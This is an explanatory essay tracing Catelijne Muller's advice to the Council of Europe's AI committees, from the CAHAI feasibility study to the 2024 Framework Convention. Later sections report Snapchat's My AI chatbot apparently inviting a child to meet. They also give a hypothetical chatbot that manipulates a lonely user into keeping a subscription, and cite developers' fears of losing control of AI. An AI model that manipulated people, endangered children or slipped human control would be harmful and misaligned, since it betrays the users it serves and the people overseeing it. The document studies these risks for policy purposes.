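# Catelijne Muller and the Council of Europe's AI treaty: from the CAHAI to the 2024 Framework Convention

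## What was the CAHAI, and what part did Catelijne Muller play in it?

The CAHAI, or Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, was the Council of Europe committee that had to examine whether an international treaty on AI was feasible. Its work began in 2019 and led to the first such treaty, the Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe adopted on 17 May 2024. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch lawyer who leads the organisation ALLAI, spoke at the committee's first meeting and then advised it under contract. ALLAI joined the committee as an observer at the end of 2020.

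The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It had 47 members until it expelled Russia in 2022. It is separate from the European Union and cannot pass laws that bind its members directly. It can draw up treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, and recommendations, which are not binding. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020), its legal director told the CAHAI that recommendations go only to member states, whereas other countries can also join a convention. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, makes the final decisions.

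The organisation's main human rights treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), and every member state is a party to it. People who believe that a state has violated their rights can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying the national courts. The articles that come up most in arguments about AI are Article 5 (liberty), Article 6 (fair trial), Article 8 (private life), Article 10 (expression), Article 11 (assembly) and Article 14 (non-discrimination). They date from 1950, and the CAHAI had to work out how far they cover what AI can do to people.

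### A committee to study a treaty

In May 2019, after a conference on AI in Helsinki, the 47 governments agreed to start work on legal frameworks for AI, as Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* recounts. The Committee of Ministers approved the CAHAI's terms of reference on 11 September 2019 and gave it until 31 December 2021. Its task, set out in the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), was to examine the "feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework for AI, based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This framework could have been a new treaty, an addition to an old one, a recommendation or some mix of these, and the committee had no authority to negotiate any of them.

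Each member state had one vote in the CAHAI, however many representatives it sent, and the other participants had none. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2021) lists 129 participants as of April 2021: 47 member states, six observer states, 24 of the organisation's own bodies, nine international organisations, 26 internet companies and associations, and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations. The companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Facebook, could join more easily than civil society groups. A firm became an observer automatically if it joined the Council of Europe's partnership with internet companies, while a civil society group had to apply. According to the Council of Europe's *How to become an observer to the CAHAI*, admission required a unanimous decision of the committee or, failing that, a referral to the Committee of Ministers.

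A small Bureau, chaired by Gregor Strojin of Slovenia with Peggy Valcke of Belgium as vice-chair, steered the work between plenary meetings. In July 2020 the plenary set the tasks of working groups, each with up to 20 experts from member states plus any participants and observers willing to contribute. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Policy Development Group* (2020), that group helped develop the feasibility study, while a Consultations and Outreach Group mapped stakeholders and prepared consultations. A Legal Frameworks Group followed in January 2021. Its task, under the Council of Europe's *Terms of Reference of the Legal Frameworks Group*, was to turn the study's findings into possible provisions. In early 2022 the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) succeeded the CAHAI and negotiated the treaty.

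### Speaker, consultant, observer

Muller worked as a lawyer in the Netherlands for more than 14 years before turning to AI policy, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Catelijne Muller*. She co-founded ALLAI, which promotes responsible AI, and sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. She was also rapporteur on AI for the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other interest groups.

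Muller first came to the CAHAI as an invited speaker. The committee held its first meeting from 18 to 20 November 2019, and the agenda in the Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019) lists her and the computer scientist Barry O'Sullivan as the first expert speakers, on 18 November, on the impact of AI on individuals and society. The headline of ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller opens first meeting of CAHAI at the Council of Europe* slightly overstates her role, since the Deputy Secretary General, Gabriella Battaini-Dragoni, opened the meeting.

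Two months later Muller was a consultant, one of three independent experts the secretariat had asked to do preparatory work for the feasibility study. All three presented outlines to the Bureau on 23–24 January 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2020) of that meeting. Alessandro Mantelero covered international legal instruments, Marcello Ienca covered ethical guidelines, and Muller covered the risks and opportunities of AI, including its impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Bureau supported her plan to link the effects of AI to specific articles of the ECHR. It also wanted her to say more about democratic systems and about practical steps developers could take to prevent violations.

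The pandemic then forced the committee to postpone its March plenary, so the Bureau met online on 27 March instead. It looked at the three drafts and asked the secretariat about their status. The Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2020) of the meeting describes the drafts as preparatory work for the study, not elements of it. The finished version of Muller's draft, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights* (2020), carries a note that its opinions do not necessarily reflect the CAHAI's position.

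She presented the report at the online plenary of 6–8 July 2020. The committee took note of it and concluded that the Policy Development Group should take its elements into account. During the debate, several delegations warned against holding back innovation. Muller agreed that regulation should not stifle innovation, but added that it should stifle irresponsible innovation. In ALLAI's *It's Human Rights Day* she dates her presentation to March 2020, though she may have been thinking of the draft. July is the safer date, because no plenary took place in March and the Bureau's list of participants for 27 March includes no consultants.

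Her position changed again at the plenary of 15–17 December 2020. The Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2021) records that the committee heard four organisations seeking observer status and unanimously admitted three, including ALLAI. The International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI, 2021), which was also admitted, dates the decision to 17 December. The criteria included what an applicant could contribute and its earlier work with international organisations, and Muller's contract that year presumably helped with both. The same plenary adopted the feasibility study, so ALLAI became an observer just as the study was finished. ALLAI announced that it would join the Legal Frameworks Group, where work on a possible treaty text was about to begin.

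Muller had no vote in any of these roles, so any influence she had depended on persuading the people who could vote. She did not represent the Netherlands, which sent its own delegate even to the Bureau meeting where she presented her outline.

### The speech of November 2019

Muller built her speech around an objection she expected from the delegates, that the law had already dealt with the issue. She raised it after each of three examples, and each time agreed that it had.

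Muller began with the case of a 14-year-old African-American girl with no criminal record. By Muller's account, police arrested the girl in 2017 for stealing a bike, an AI system rated her as likely to reoffend, and she spent three nights in jail before the police released her without charges. Around the same time, a white man with a long record got a low score, went free on bail and almost immediately committed another crime. Muller blamed the historical data behind the system, which people wrongly treat as fact. She named neither the system nor the place, and two cases cannot show that a system is biased; that would require comparing its errors across many defendants. She thought the rights to non-discrimination, a fair trial and liberty were at stake. The fair trial concern applies even to an unbiased score, because a judge who cannot see how the score was produced will struggle to give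 reasons for a decision based on it.

Her next example was the protests in Hong Kong that autumn, where people were tearing down lamp posts with cameras on them and wearing masks to hide from facial recognition. Muller warned that the technology was spreading in Europe too, and pointed to the bans and moratoria on police use in parts of the United States. She cited privacy, assembly and free speech, along with a right to "human integrity" that in her view protects a person's face, voice, gait and posture. The ECHR has no article of that name, but in her 2020 report she places integrity under Article 8, which the Strasbourg court interprets as covering a person's physical and psychological integrity.

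Muller's next example was Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that built profiles of voters from Facebook data and used them to target advertisements at people it thought it could influence. She said that rights to privacy and "freedom of choice" already covered this. This is her weakest example. The right to privacy clearly applies to the collection of the data, but the ECHR contains no right to freedom of choice, and the closest right is the one to free elections in the first Protocol. Muller later conceded that the influence of such micro-targeting remains uncertain.

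Muller gave the delegates three tasks. They should make sure that existing rights hold up in a world with AI. They should also find out where those rights do not function properly when AI is involved, and fix that. Finally, and "most importantly", they should be brave enough to ask what she called Question Zero, which is whether we want to use the technology at all, even if it were flawless, free of bias, safe and transparent.

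Her examples fit that last task unevenly. Removing the bias from the bail score would resolve much of the complaint, but perfecting facial recognition would leave the protester in Hong Kong worse off, because the camera would recognise him every time. Question Zero is most compelling in cases like this, where the harm comes from the system working as intended. Muller suggested some answers, such as allowing brain-machine interfaces only in controlled settings like hospitals, or facial recognition only against an actual threat and with a judge's warrant. She also listed emotion detection "without scientific proof", which fits oddly because a technology that does not work can be rejected for that reason alone.

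Muller's term for asking Question Zero is human-in-command. It means that people oversee an AI system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it. She also defines two narrower terms, in wording that follows the EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which is often neither possible nor desirable. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the design and then monitor the system in operation.

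With the bail score, a human in the loop would be an officer who checks each rating before acting on it, and a human on the loop would be a team that watches the error rates. Of the three, only a human in command can decide that courts should do without such scores. The categories overlap a little, because Muller also counts the ability to override a single decision as part of human-in-command.

### Question Zero and the proportionality test

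Human rights law already has a test for whether a state may do something intrusive. Under Article 8, and similarly under Articles 10 and 11, a court first asks whether the state has interfered with the right. If it has, the interference must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as public safety, and be "necessary in a democratic society". The Strasbourg court interprets "necessary" to mean that the interference must answer a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim. The test applies even when the technology works correctly. A perfectly accurate face scanner still interferes with private life, and a court can find its use unjustified.

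National courts had begun to apply this test to AI by the time Muller wrote her report, and she cites three rulings. On her reading, a Dutch court found that a law on detecting welfare fraud, which potentially allowed the use of AI, violated Article 8, and a French court found the same of facial recognition in schools. The High Court in Cardiff accepted that facial recognition affects Article 8 rights but held the use before it to be proportionate. (The Court of Appeal partly reversed the Cardiff ruling in August 2020, chiefly because the rules left police officers too much discretion. It did not disturb the finding on proportionality.)

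A court can therefore already answer Question Zero either way for a particular use by a public authority. Muller's answers also look much like proportionality. A warrant and an actual threat are the sort of conditions a judge would require. In her report, she would allow exceptional use of the most intrusive technologies only where it is "evidence based, necessary and proportionate".

Question Zero differs from court review mostly in timing and scale. Courts usually rule once a system is in use and someone has complained. By then, as Muller told the delegates, people tend to accept that the technology is there and only try to fix its flaws. A parliament can ask the question beforehand, and about a whole class of uses. Judges mostly weigh one interference with one claimant's rights, though the Dutch court judged the law itself. A practice that looks tolerable in each single case may still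 change a society when it affects millions of people. Question Zero also applies to companies and the police alike, whereas the ECHR binds states and covers a shop that analyses its customers' faces only indirectly, through the state's duty to protect people from one another.

This question makes more sense for lawmakers to settle before any court has to weigh a particular case. It is not a legal test, because it has no steps or standard of proof and leaves open who "we" are. Two people who disagree about facial recognition will probably still disagree after asking it.

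Muller's own use of the question moved in that direction. In 2019 it was the most important of her three tasks, and she posed it on the assumption that the technology was flawless. In the 2020 report it comes up where existing rights fail to protect people adequately or in time, and the question is whether to allow a particular system or use, "and if so, under what conditions". The possible answers now included bans and moratoria, new or adapted human rights, and democratic oversight of a specific system. This version is less striking than the original but more useful to someone drafting a treaty. When she put the question to the plenary in July 2020, she paired it with "red zones", where severe restrictions would apply, and "green zones", where AI could develop.

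## What did the feasibility study conclude, and what did it take from her advice?

The *Feasibility Study* that the CAHAI adopted on 17 December 2020 concluded that existing law already applies to AI but leaves gaps, and that filling them would probably require both binding and non-binding instruments. It left open which kind of treaty the binding part should be. Seven of the study's footnotes cite Muller's June 2020 report, and several other passages repeat her wording without a footnote.

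### No legal vacuum, but gaps

The committee saw "no legal vacuum", but it did see gaps. Human rights treaties apply whatever technology a state uses, so a police force that discriminates with the help of software breaks the same rules as one that does so without it. There were also many ethical guidelines, but these work only if the people they address choose to follow them. Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 116 such documents for the committee and found that they agree on general principles but tend to disagree sharply about what to do in practice. Only four member states reported having laws written specifically for AI, on subjects such as self-driving cars.

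One gap is that existing treaties state rights in very general terms. The right to a fair trial, for example, does not specify whether defendants can examine an AI system that produced evidence against them. Judges might disagree on whether Article 6 includes this, so people would get unequal protection. The committee suggested making such rights more specific, for instance by adding a right to see and challenge AI-based evidence. It also suggested that the ban on discrimination could require developers to look for unjust bias throughout a system's life.

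AI can also treat people unfairly in ways that discrimination law does not cover. The committee borrowed an example from the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in which an online shop finds that people who use a certain web browser will pay more, so it charges them more. Discrimination law does not help these customers because browser choice is not a protected characteristic like sex or ethnicity.

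The committee also found no explicit legal guarantee of human oversight, technical robustness, transparency or explainability. The closest thing was Convention 108+, the 2018 revision of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which limits significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. But it covers only personal data, and the word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a decision may fall outside the rule if an official glances at a score and approves it. The lack of guarantees weakens other rights too, since people who cannot find out how a system reached its decision will struggle to show that it discriminated against them.

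Finally, existing law did little about harm to society as a whole. People can go to court when a state violates their rights, but it is much less clear who can sue when targeted disinformation distorts an election. The committee thought protecting democracy and the rule of law required public oversight and clear duties for those who build and use AI. It saw this as something the Council of Europe could add to the European Commission's plans, which focused on fundamental rights.

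The committee also made an economic argument. Developers who do not know which rules apply may hold back useful products, and differing national rules can hinder trade, especially for small countries that depend on their neighbours' regulation. This gave the delegations that had worried about innovation in July their own reason to support common rules.

### Which kind of instrument?

The first option was a protocol to the ECHR, which could add new rights or adapt existing ones. The committee considered this the strongest commitment states could make to protecting those rights. The Strasbourg court might eventually read some of the new rights into the existing text, but with a protocol people would not have to wait for a suitable case to reach it. However, a protocol is poorly suited to detailed requirements, and it binds only the states that ratify it. The committee also worried about the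 court, which already had too many cases and might lack the technical knowledge to decide those about AI.

States could instead update existing treaties. Convention 108+ was attractive because national data protection authorities already existed and could take on AI. However, that treaty deals with individuals and their personal data, and the Budapest Convention deals with cybercrime, so states would have to amend several treaties to cover everything. They had also only just finished revising Convention 108, and the new version was not yet in force. The committee considered combining updated treaties with an ECHR protocol, but noted that this would be slow when AI was spreading quickly.

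A new treaty could be either a convention or a framework convention, which are equally binding on the states that ratify them. A convention typically creates specific rights and obligations, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves each state considerable freedom in how to meet them.

A convention could, for example, give a person who has been refused a loan by an AI system a right to an explanation. Under a framework convention, the state would typically have to make sure such explanations are available, but the person could not rely on that right until the state had passed its own law.

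The committee saw advantages in a detailed convention, which would give people stronger protection and companies the same rules across borders. But it thought detailed obligations might be premature. States might refuse to sign a rigid treaty, and if they did sign, it could hold back valuable research. A framework convention would reduce both risks, and states could add more detailed protocols later. The committee thought this approach could suit AI particularly well, although each protocol would need its own ratification and the extra layers could make compliance harder. Its main example of a framework convention was the Council of Europe's convention on national minorities.

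A weakness of both kinds of treaty is that a state can vote for one and then never ratify it. Both also have the advantage of being open to countries outside the Council of Europe. At the time, Convention 108 had 55 parties and the Budapest Convention had 64, each more than the organisation's own membership.

The last main option was soft law, such as recommendations, guidelines and certification schemes. States can adopt these quickly and revise them easily. But the committee concluded that voluntary measures were not enough on their own, because they lack effective enforcement and cannot replace states' duty to protect people under the ECHR.

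The committee favoured a general treaty for all sectors, with more detailed instruments for particular ones. It described the treaty only as "a convention or framework convention". Its wish for a text that was not "overly prescriptive" fits a framework convention better, but a short convention could meet it too. The committee was also cautious in its request to the Committee of Ministers, asking for instructions to work out the elements of a legal framework, which "could include a binding legal instrument".

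The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had pushed in the same direction as Muller in October 2020, when it recommended a binding instrument, possibly a convention.

### Muller's report and the seven footnotes

Muller's 20-page report for the committee begins with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. She then proposes measures within existing law, including a registry listing each AI application's risk class, a legal duty to assess a system's impact, and stricter rules for public procurement. The report ends with Question Zero, her red lines and her proposals for new human rights.

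The Council of Europe study cites this report at the following points:

| Footnote | Point in the study | Cited alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | AI poses challenges for human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes |
| 29 | Surveillance can change how people behave and shift power towards those who watch them | No |
| 115 | AI has adverse effects on human rights beyond non-discrimination | Yes |
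| 121 | More specific provisions could translate existing rights to AI | No |
| 127 | Existing law does not sufficiently protect principles such as oversight and transparency | No |
| 173 | A legal structure could oblige private companies to comply with certain rights | Yes |
| 177 | A protocol to the ECHR could contain new or adapted rights | Yes |

The study cites the other consultants' reports less often, Alessandro Mantelero's in four footnotes and Ienca and Vayena's in two. But counting footnotes slightly overstates Muller's influence, because the committee wrote that it supported Mantelero's conclusions and agreed with the general findings of Ienca and Vayena, and it made no such statement about her report.

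Ienca and Vayena also did more than Muller to shape the committee's proposals. The committee built these around nine principles, including human dignity, transparency and accountability. According to footnote 143, the principles came from Ienca and Vayena's report and the committee's own discussions.

The Policy Development Group prepared the study, drawing on many sources besides Muller's report, including work by academics and EU bodies. A footnote to her report shows that the drafters used it at that point, but not that they would have reached a different conclusion without it.

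### Three requests compared

Muller thought that many people who build and use AI were unaware of its effects on human rights. As a first step, she proposed "translating" the rights in the ECHR to AI, and wrote that a framework convention could do this. The Council of Europe study similarly suggests a "translation or concretisation" of existing rights, and credits her along with Mantelero and two academic works. Muller was concerned about the lack of awareness, while the committee was mainly concerned that vague rights would lead to uneven protection.

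The committee did not mention a framework convention at this point, and it did not cite Muller when it discussed that option later. She named the form of treaty that states eventually chose, but the study does not show that they got the idea from her. The Council of Europe already had a framework convention on minorities, so its lawyers would have known about this form of treaty without her advice.

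The committee borrowed much more clearly from Muller's proposal for a legal duty on companies. She suggested a structure that would legally oblige private actors to comply with human rights and give people access to justice if those actors did not. The committee wrote that a legal structure obliging private actors to comply with "specific rights and requirements" might be appropriate and would secure access to justice. In footnote 173, it cites the page of her report and repeats her remark that this means going beyond the Council of Europe's existing recommendation on business and human rights.

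The committee's version is more cautious. Muller worried that a handful of large technology companies could alter social and even democratic structures. She asked whether states should accept this power and make sure companies use it responsibly, or challenge it. The committee made the narrower point that public bodies buy AI from companies whose interests do not always match the public's.

This request does not fit easily with Muller's suggestion of a framework convention, which would not normally let someone sue a company directly. Such a convention could require states to pass laws allowing these suits, but people would then depend on how each state chose to carry out that duty.

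**New human rights.** Muller listed five new or adapted rights for the committee to consider:

- a right to human autonomy, agency and oversight over AI
- a right to transparency and an explanation, even where a system uses no personal data
- a separate right to physical, psychological and moral integrity, to protect people from AI profiling and emotion recognition
- a stronger right to privacy against mass surveillance
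- a right to data privacy that covers indiscriminate online tracking

The committee agreed that an ECHR protocol could contain new rights, but said these could come from its own list. It cited Muller's list as a further reference in footnote 177. The committee did not go on to recommend a protocol, so the citation had no particular effect.

Some of the rights Muller proposed still appear on the committee's own list. One is a separate right to integrity "in light of AI-based profiling and affect recognition", which is almost exactly her wording. Another is a right to an explanation of how a system functions, what logic it follows and how it affects a person's interests. Neither entry cites her. The right to an explanation may come from a common source, because Muller cites an article by Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, for it.

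The committee took up Muller's practical proposals only in part. She wanted a legal duty to assess the impact of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee supported an assessment covering the same three areas and proposed a common model for it, but left states to decide which compliance measures to make mandatory. It said only that organisations building AI should consider public registers.

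### Wording without a footnote

The study draws on Muller's work more than its footnotes show. She wrote that adding criteria such as fairness and transparency to procurement rules would ensure that governments used only compatible systems and would give companies an economic incentive to build them. The committee made the same two points in nearly the same words. The study's passage on remedies also follows hers closely, including the argument that AI has "a myriad of applications" and therefore needs remedies tailored to each.

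Two earlier drafts help to show how this happened. In the first, the Council of Europe's *Draft Feasibility Study* (2020), dated 13 October, the section on risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law follows the order of Muller's report and repeats several of her sentences. According to an editorial note, her report already covers the subject in detail, and the drafters could summarise the section or drop it. This is good evidence that they had her report in front of them as they worked.

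The second is the Council of Europe's *Draft Feasibility Study* (2020) of 11 November. By then the drafters had rewritten the chapter and adopted some of Muller's headings almost word for word. Small edits show how the text was carried from one version to the next. Muller had written that AI can help with "hazardous, heavy, exhausting, dirty, unpleasant, repetitive or boring work". The October draft has the full list, the November draft leaves out "dirty", and the final study has the shorter version.

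Question Zero did not last as long. The October draft used the phrase without crediting Muller, and said the answer depends on the type of AI system and the stage of its development or use. It also questioned the value of sorting technologies into "positive" and "problematic". The phrase "Question Zero" is missing from the November chapter on risks and from the final study.

### How the red lines changed

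The opposite happened with the red lines. In October, the chapter on risks mentioned "red" and "green" areas but had no passage on when states could allow exceptional use of the most dangerous systems. By 11 November, the chapter had such a passage, which closely resembles Muller's. Both texts allow exceptional use only "in controlled environments and (if applicable) for limited periods of time", with the same brackets. The final Council of Europe study keeps this wording, again without citing her.

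Muller wanted any exceptional use to be evidence based, necessary and proportionate. The committee instead required a basis in law, necessity in a democratic society and proportionality to a legitimate aim, which is essentially the test that courts already apply under the ECHR. This wording fits more easily into human rights law, but it drops the explicit demand for evidence. That matters for emotion recognition, which Muller considered scientifically unfounded. Her conditions would require a state to show that the technology works before using it. A court applying the committee's conditions could still consider how weak the evidence is when deciding whether the use is necessary, but the text does not require it to.

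The passage changed again before the committee adopted it. In November the drafters wanted states to consider "strong restrictions", a phrase also used in Muller's report, on systems with significant or unknown risks. The final study refers instead to "additional regulatory measures or other restrictions". This wording sounds weaker, but the committee strengthened the text elsewhere. It kept bans and moratoria as a last resort, and added potential prohibitions to its advice on systems whose harm might be irreversible. It also argued for international agreement on red lines, so that a country banning a system does not put its own companies at a disadvantage.

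The committee gave fewer examples of possible red lines than Muller did. It named biometric recognition and other tracking systems that risk leading to mass surveillance or social scoring, as well as covert manipulation of individuals. Muller's list covered indiscriminate biometric recognition by states or companies, whether or not it led to mass surveillance, as well as deep fakes, covert AI systems and interfaces between humans and AI. The committee dealt with covert systems partly through a proposed right to know when one is interacting with AI. It discussed deep fakes as a threat to public debate but did not list them as a possible red line. Its examples also left out interfaces between humans and AI, which Muller had wanted to confine to settings such as hospitals.

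## What did she ask the treaty's negotiators to include?

Muller asked the negotiators for three new principles: AI should not manipulate people, humans should keep agency over AI, and companies should not experiment on the public with it. She made the request at the sixth plenary of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), held from 31 May to 2 June 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. She also wanted the Council of Europe's Committee on Bioethics to help the CAI with technology that connects AI to the brain.

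### From study to negotiation

The CAHAI spent 2021 working out what a treaty could contain. In May the Council of Europe's foreign ministers gave priority to a legal framework for AI, possibly a binding one for all sectors. In *Progress Report*, Valcke and Villa (2021) describe how the Legal Frameworks Group, which they co-chaired, divided the subject among seven subgroups, including one on red lines. The secretariat turned some of the results into mock treaty articles to show members how they would fit together. In September the CAHAI's chair, Gregor Strojin, reminded the group that it was not drafting a treaty and could produce only a "grocery list".

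The CAHAI adopted the finished list, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), at its last plenary, from 30 November to 2 December 2021. The committee recommended a binding treaty, whereas a year earlier it had written only that a framework "could include" one. It preferred a mix of rights that people could claim directly and duties for states. People affected by decisions made with AI would have the right to challenge those decisions, to know when they were dealing with a machine and to choose a human instead. States could ban systems that posed an unacceptable risk, but only if no other measure would work equally well.

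In September the Legal Frameworks Group had agreed to leave examples of such systems out of the text, but the final version includes some: biometric systems that identify people or infer their emotions, and social scoring that decides who gets essential services. Covert manipulation, which the feasibility study had listed as a possible red line, is no longer among the examples. The committee thought the treaty should consider how AI shapes public opinion, but that separate instruments could deal with micro-targeting and deep fakes. Some civil society groups involved in the process were disappointed with the overall outcome. ECNL's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021) describes the recommendations as falling far short of what was needed.

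ALLAI's contribution that year is unclear. Valcke and Villa list Muller as its representative in the Legal Frameworks Group, and her colleague Christofer Talvitie attended the September meeting. Nobody from ALLAI appears on the participant lists for the July and final plenaries or the October meeting of the Policy Development Group. The reports of the July, September and October meetings record no contribution from ALLAI, but this is weak evidence that it made none, because the reports mostly credit ideas to "members" or "delegations" and much of the work took place in the subgroups.

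The CAI began work in April 2022. On 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Committee of Ministers asked it to draw up a binding international instrument. As the work began, Muller told ALLAI's readers that the CAI would be developing "probably the most important document of our time", which would determine what a world with AI looks like, but she did not say what it should include. ALLAI's co-founder Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher, wanted researchers to stay involved, because rules written without understanding how AI works might fail to achieve their aims.

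### The 2022 article on manipulation

Muller had set out a fuller argument a few days earlier, on 28 March 2022, in *Our Minds, Monitored and Manipulated*, a Verfassungsblog article written with Talvitie and Noah Schöppl. It describes how online services and sensors record what people do, AI sorts them into profiles, and companies or politicians use the profiles to influence them. The largest platforms earn most of their money from advertisers, so their recommender systems choose whatever keeps people watching. The three writers argue that when campaigns use the same systems to sell political ideas, this favours extreme and false content. People also end up with less information in common, which makes public debate harder.

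Their evidence for the damage is uneven. They cite an estimate that bots produced almost a fifth of the Twitter discussions during the 2016 US presidential election, but this measures how much the bots posted, not whether they changed anyone's mind. They also list countries where AI-driven propaganda has distorted elections, including China, which has no competitive national elections. They think the harm builds up from many small acts and cannot be traced to a single event, which may well be true but makes the claim difficult to test.

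They are more convincing on the weaknesses of the laws the European Union was then considering. One proposal would have stopped political campaigns from targeting people on the basis of sensitive data, such as their religion or political opinions, unless they consented. But a campaign could combine location data, purchases and search history to find 35-year-old women in Paris who care about the environment, without asking anyone about their politics. Consent would not help much either, since few people have time to read what they agree to and nobody can foresee every later use of their data. Explaining to people why they received an advertisement also leaves them to protect themselves, whereas the three wrote that "people should be able to do nothing and still be protected".

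They proposed making an internet without tracking and profiling the default, and widening the EU's planned ban on manipulative AI. In their new version of Question Zero, people would first decide what sort of society they want and then where AI could help to bring it about. This version is broader than the original, which was about a particular technology, and harder to turn into a rule.

### The intervention of 2023

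By the sixth plenary the CAI was finishing its first reading of a draft treaty. In her intervention, which ALLAI published, Muller took most of her examples from the chatbots that had recently come into wide use.

She began with AI's growing ability to manipulate and deceive people without their knowing. She said that My AI, a ChatGPT-based chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, had tried to arrange a meeting with a young boy at Amsterdam Central Station. She added that the US Federal Trade Commission had warned companies about using AI to steer people into decisions they would not otherwise make. To address this, she suggested that the treaty could include a "principle of non-manipulation by AI".

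She asked for a principle of human agency because some of the people building the most powerful systems believed that humans could lose control of them. She gave no example.

Muller returned to My AI to argue for non-experimentation. Snapchat had told the public that it had fixed the problem and now warned users that the chatbot was experimental. Muller objected that "society is not a lab" and that companies should especially not experiment on children. She accepted that releasing an imperfect product and patching it later might work for some tools, but did not want this to become the normal way to introduce AI.

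Finally, she mentioned that Neuralink had just received approval from the US Food and Drug Administration to test brain-machine interfaces on humans. The Committee on Bioethics had done extensive work on neurotechnology, including the role of AI in decoding human thought. She proposed that the CAI ask the bioethics committee to help develop a position for the treaty.

The Council of Europe's report of the meeting does not mention Muller, ALLAI or the bioethics request. It lists the need to take account of large language models among the points raised on the draft, but does not identify who raised it.

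### Manipulation and persuasion

Muller described manipulation as influence that people do not notice and that leads them to decisions they would not have made otherwise. Manipulation gets around people's judgment by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, instead of giving them something they can weigh and reject, as persuasion does. A changed decision is not enough to show manipulation, because a doctor who convinces a patient to stop smoking has changed one too.

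Influence can be manipulative without being hidden. Suppose a chatbot works out from a user's messages that she is lonely, and tells her how much it will miss her whenever she tries to cancel her subscription. Most people would call this manipulation, even though she can read every word. A law that covered only hidden techniques would not cover it.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether intention matters. The 2022 article proposed a ban on AI "aimed at" deception or distorting people's behaviour. That ban would probably not cover My AI, since nothing in Muller's account suggests that Snapchat wanted its chatbot to invite a child to a station. Her example looks more like a dangerous product fault than manipulation. A law based on effects alone would cover it, but would also punish companies for effects they could not have foreseen. A more workable rule would require companies to look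 for foreseeable manipulation and prevent it, and would impose stricter duties where children use the system.

Proof is also difficult, because a user can hardly show what she would have decided without the chatbot. The company often can, by giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing what they do, so regulators would need access to such tests. The law would also have to allow ordinary campaigning, which often appeals to people's emotions and which Article 10 of the ECHR protects.

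### What agency would require

"Human agency over AI" could mean that people can challenge or refuse an AI system's decisions about them. The CAHAI had already covered much of this in its final document, in which it called for human oversight throughout a system's life and a right to human review when public authorities use AI to make decisions, with some exceptions.

Human review of a benefits decision does nothing to address Muller's worry about losing control of the AI systems themselves. For that, a state would have to impose duties on developers before anything went wrong. It could require them to test what a system can do on its own, restrict its access to other computers, and show that they can shut it down. A regulator would need enough expertise to check their claims and the power to stop a release. Even then, a Council of Europe treaty could not cover military systems, because national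 defence is outside the organisation's remit.

If engineers do not know how to build a reliable off switch that the law requires, the state must either drop the requirement or forbid the system. This choice raises Question Zero again, although Muller did not use the phrase in her intervention. The agency principle depends on an answer, because a duty to keep control has little effect if companies may go ahead without meeting it.

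### Experiments on the public

Taken literally, a ban on experimenting on the public would also forbid some sensible precautions. Developers cannot find every fault in a chatbot before release, because users will try things that no tester thought of. Releasing it to a few thousand people first is still an experiment, but it is usually safer than releasing it to everyone at once.

Medicine deals with this by regulating experiments. Researchers need approval from an ethics committee and the informed consent of participants, who can leave at any time. In 2021 the CAHAI's secretariat had suggested a similar rule for AI, based on the Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine, which would have required states to set up ethics reviews before AI research began. But according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021), the delegations were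 divided on regulating research and thought it might be better to leave the issue out of the treaty.

The CAHAI's final document instead favours free research, within the limits of safety and human rights. It also encourages "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. Muller's principle partly reopened the question, though she was concerned with products companies had already released rather than research.

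Her principle is compatible with sandboxes, and with staged release under certain conditions. Users would have to know that they were in a test and be free to refuse. The company would move to a larger group only if the previous stage had gone well, and someone outside the company could stop the process. Snapchat's warning that My AI was experimental may have told users they were in a test, though a child may not understand it, and it meets none of the other conditions. Users' consent is also not always enough. The owner of a self-driving car can agree to a test, but the pedestrians around it cannot, so a regulator has to decide for them.

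Neuralink is an odd example to put next to Snapchat, because by Muller's own account it had obtained a regulator's approval before testing its device on people. She wanted something close to that for chatbots. But her concern about brain-machine interfaces was that AI can help decode what people think, and approval of a medical device does not determine who may use that information. Asking the Committee on Bioethics for advice was the easiest of her requests to grant, because it committed states to nothing. But the CAI expected to finish the treaty early in 2024, which left little time for a new subject.

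### What generative AI changed

Generative AI changed Muller's examples more than her concerns. In 2020 she was mostly worried about systems that watch and classify people, such as facial recognition and profiling. By 2023 she was also worried about systems that talk to people. She had already discussed manipulation in her 2019 speech and in the 2022 article, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. In those cases people used AI to influence others, whereas My AI had apparently invited the boy without anyone telling it to.

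Agency had also been on her 2020 list of possible human rights, when she was thinking of people's control over the systems that affect them. The possibility that even developers might lose control of their systems gave her another reason to include it, though she was careful to attribute that warning to the developers.

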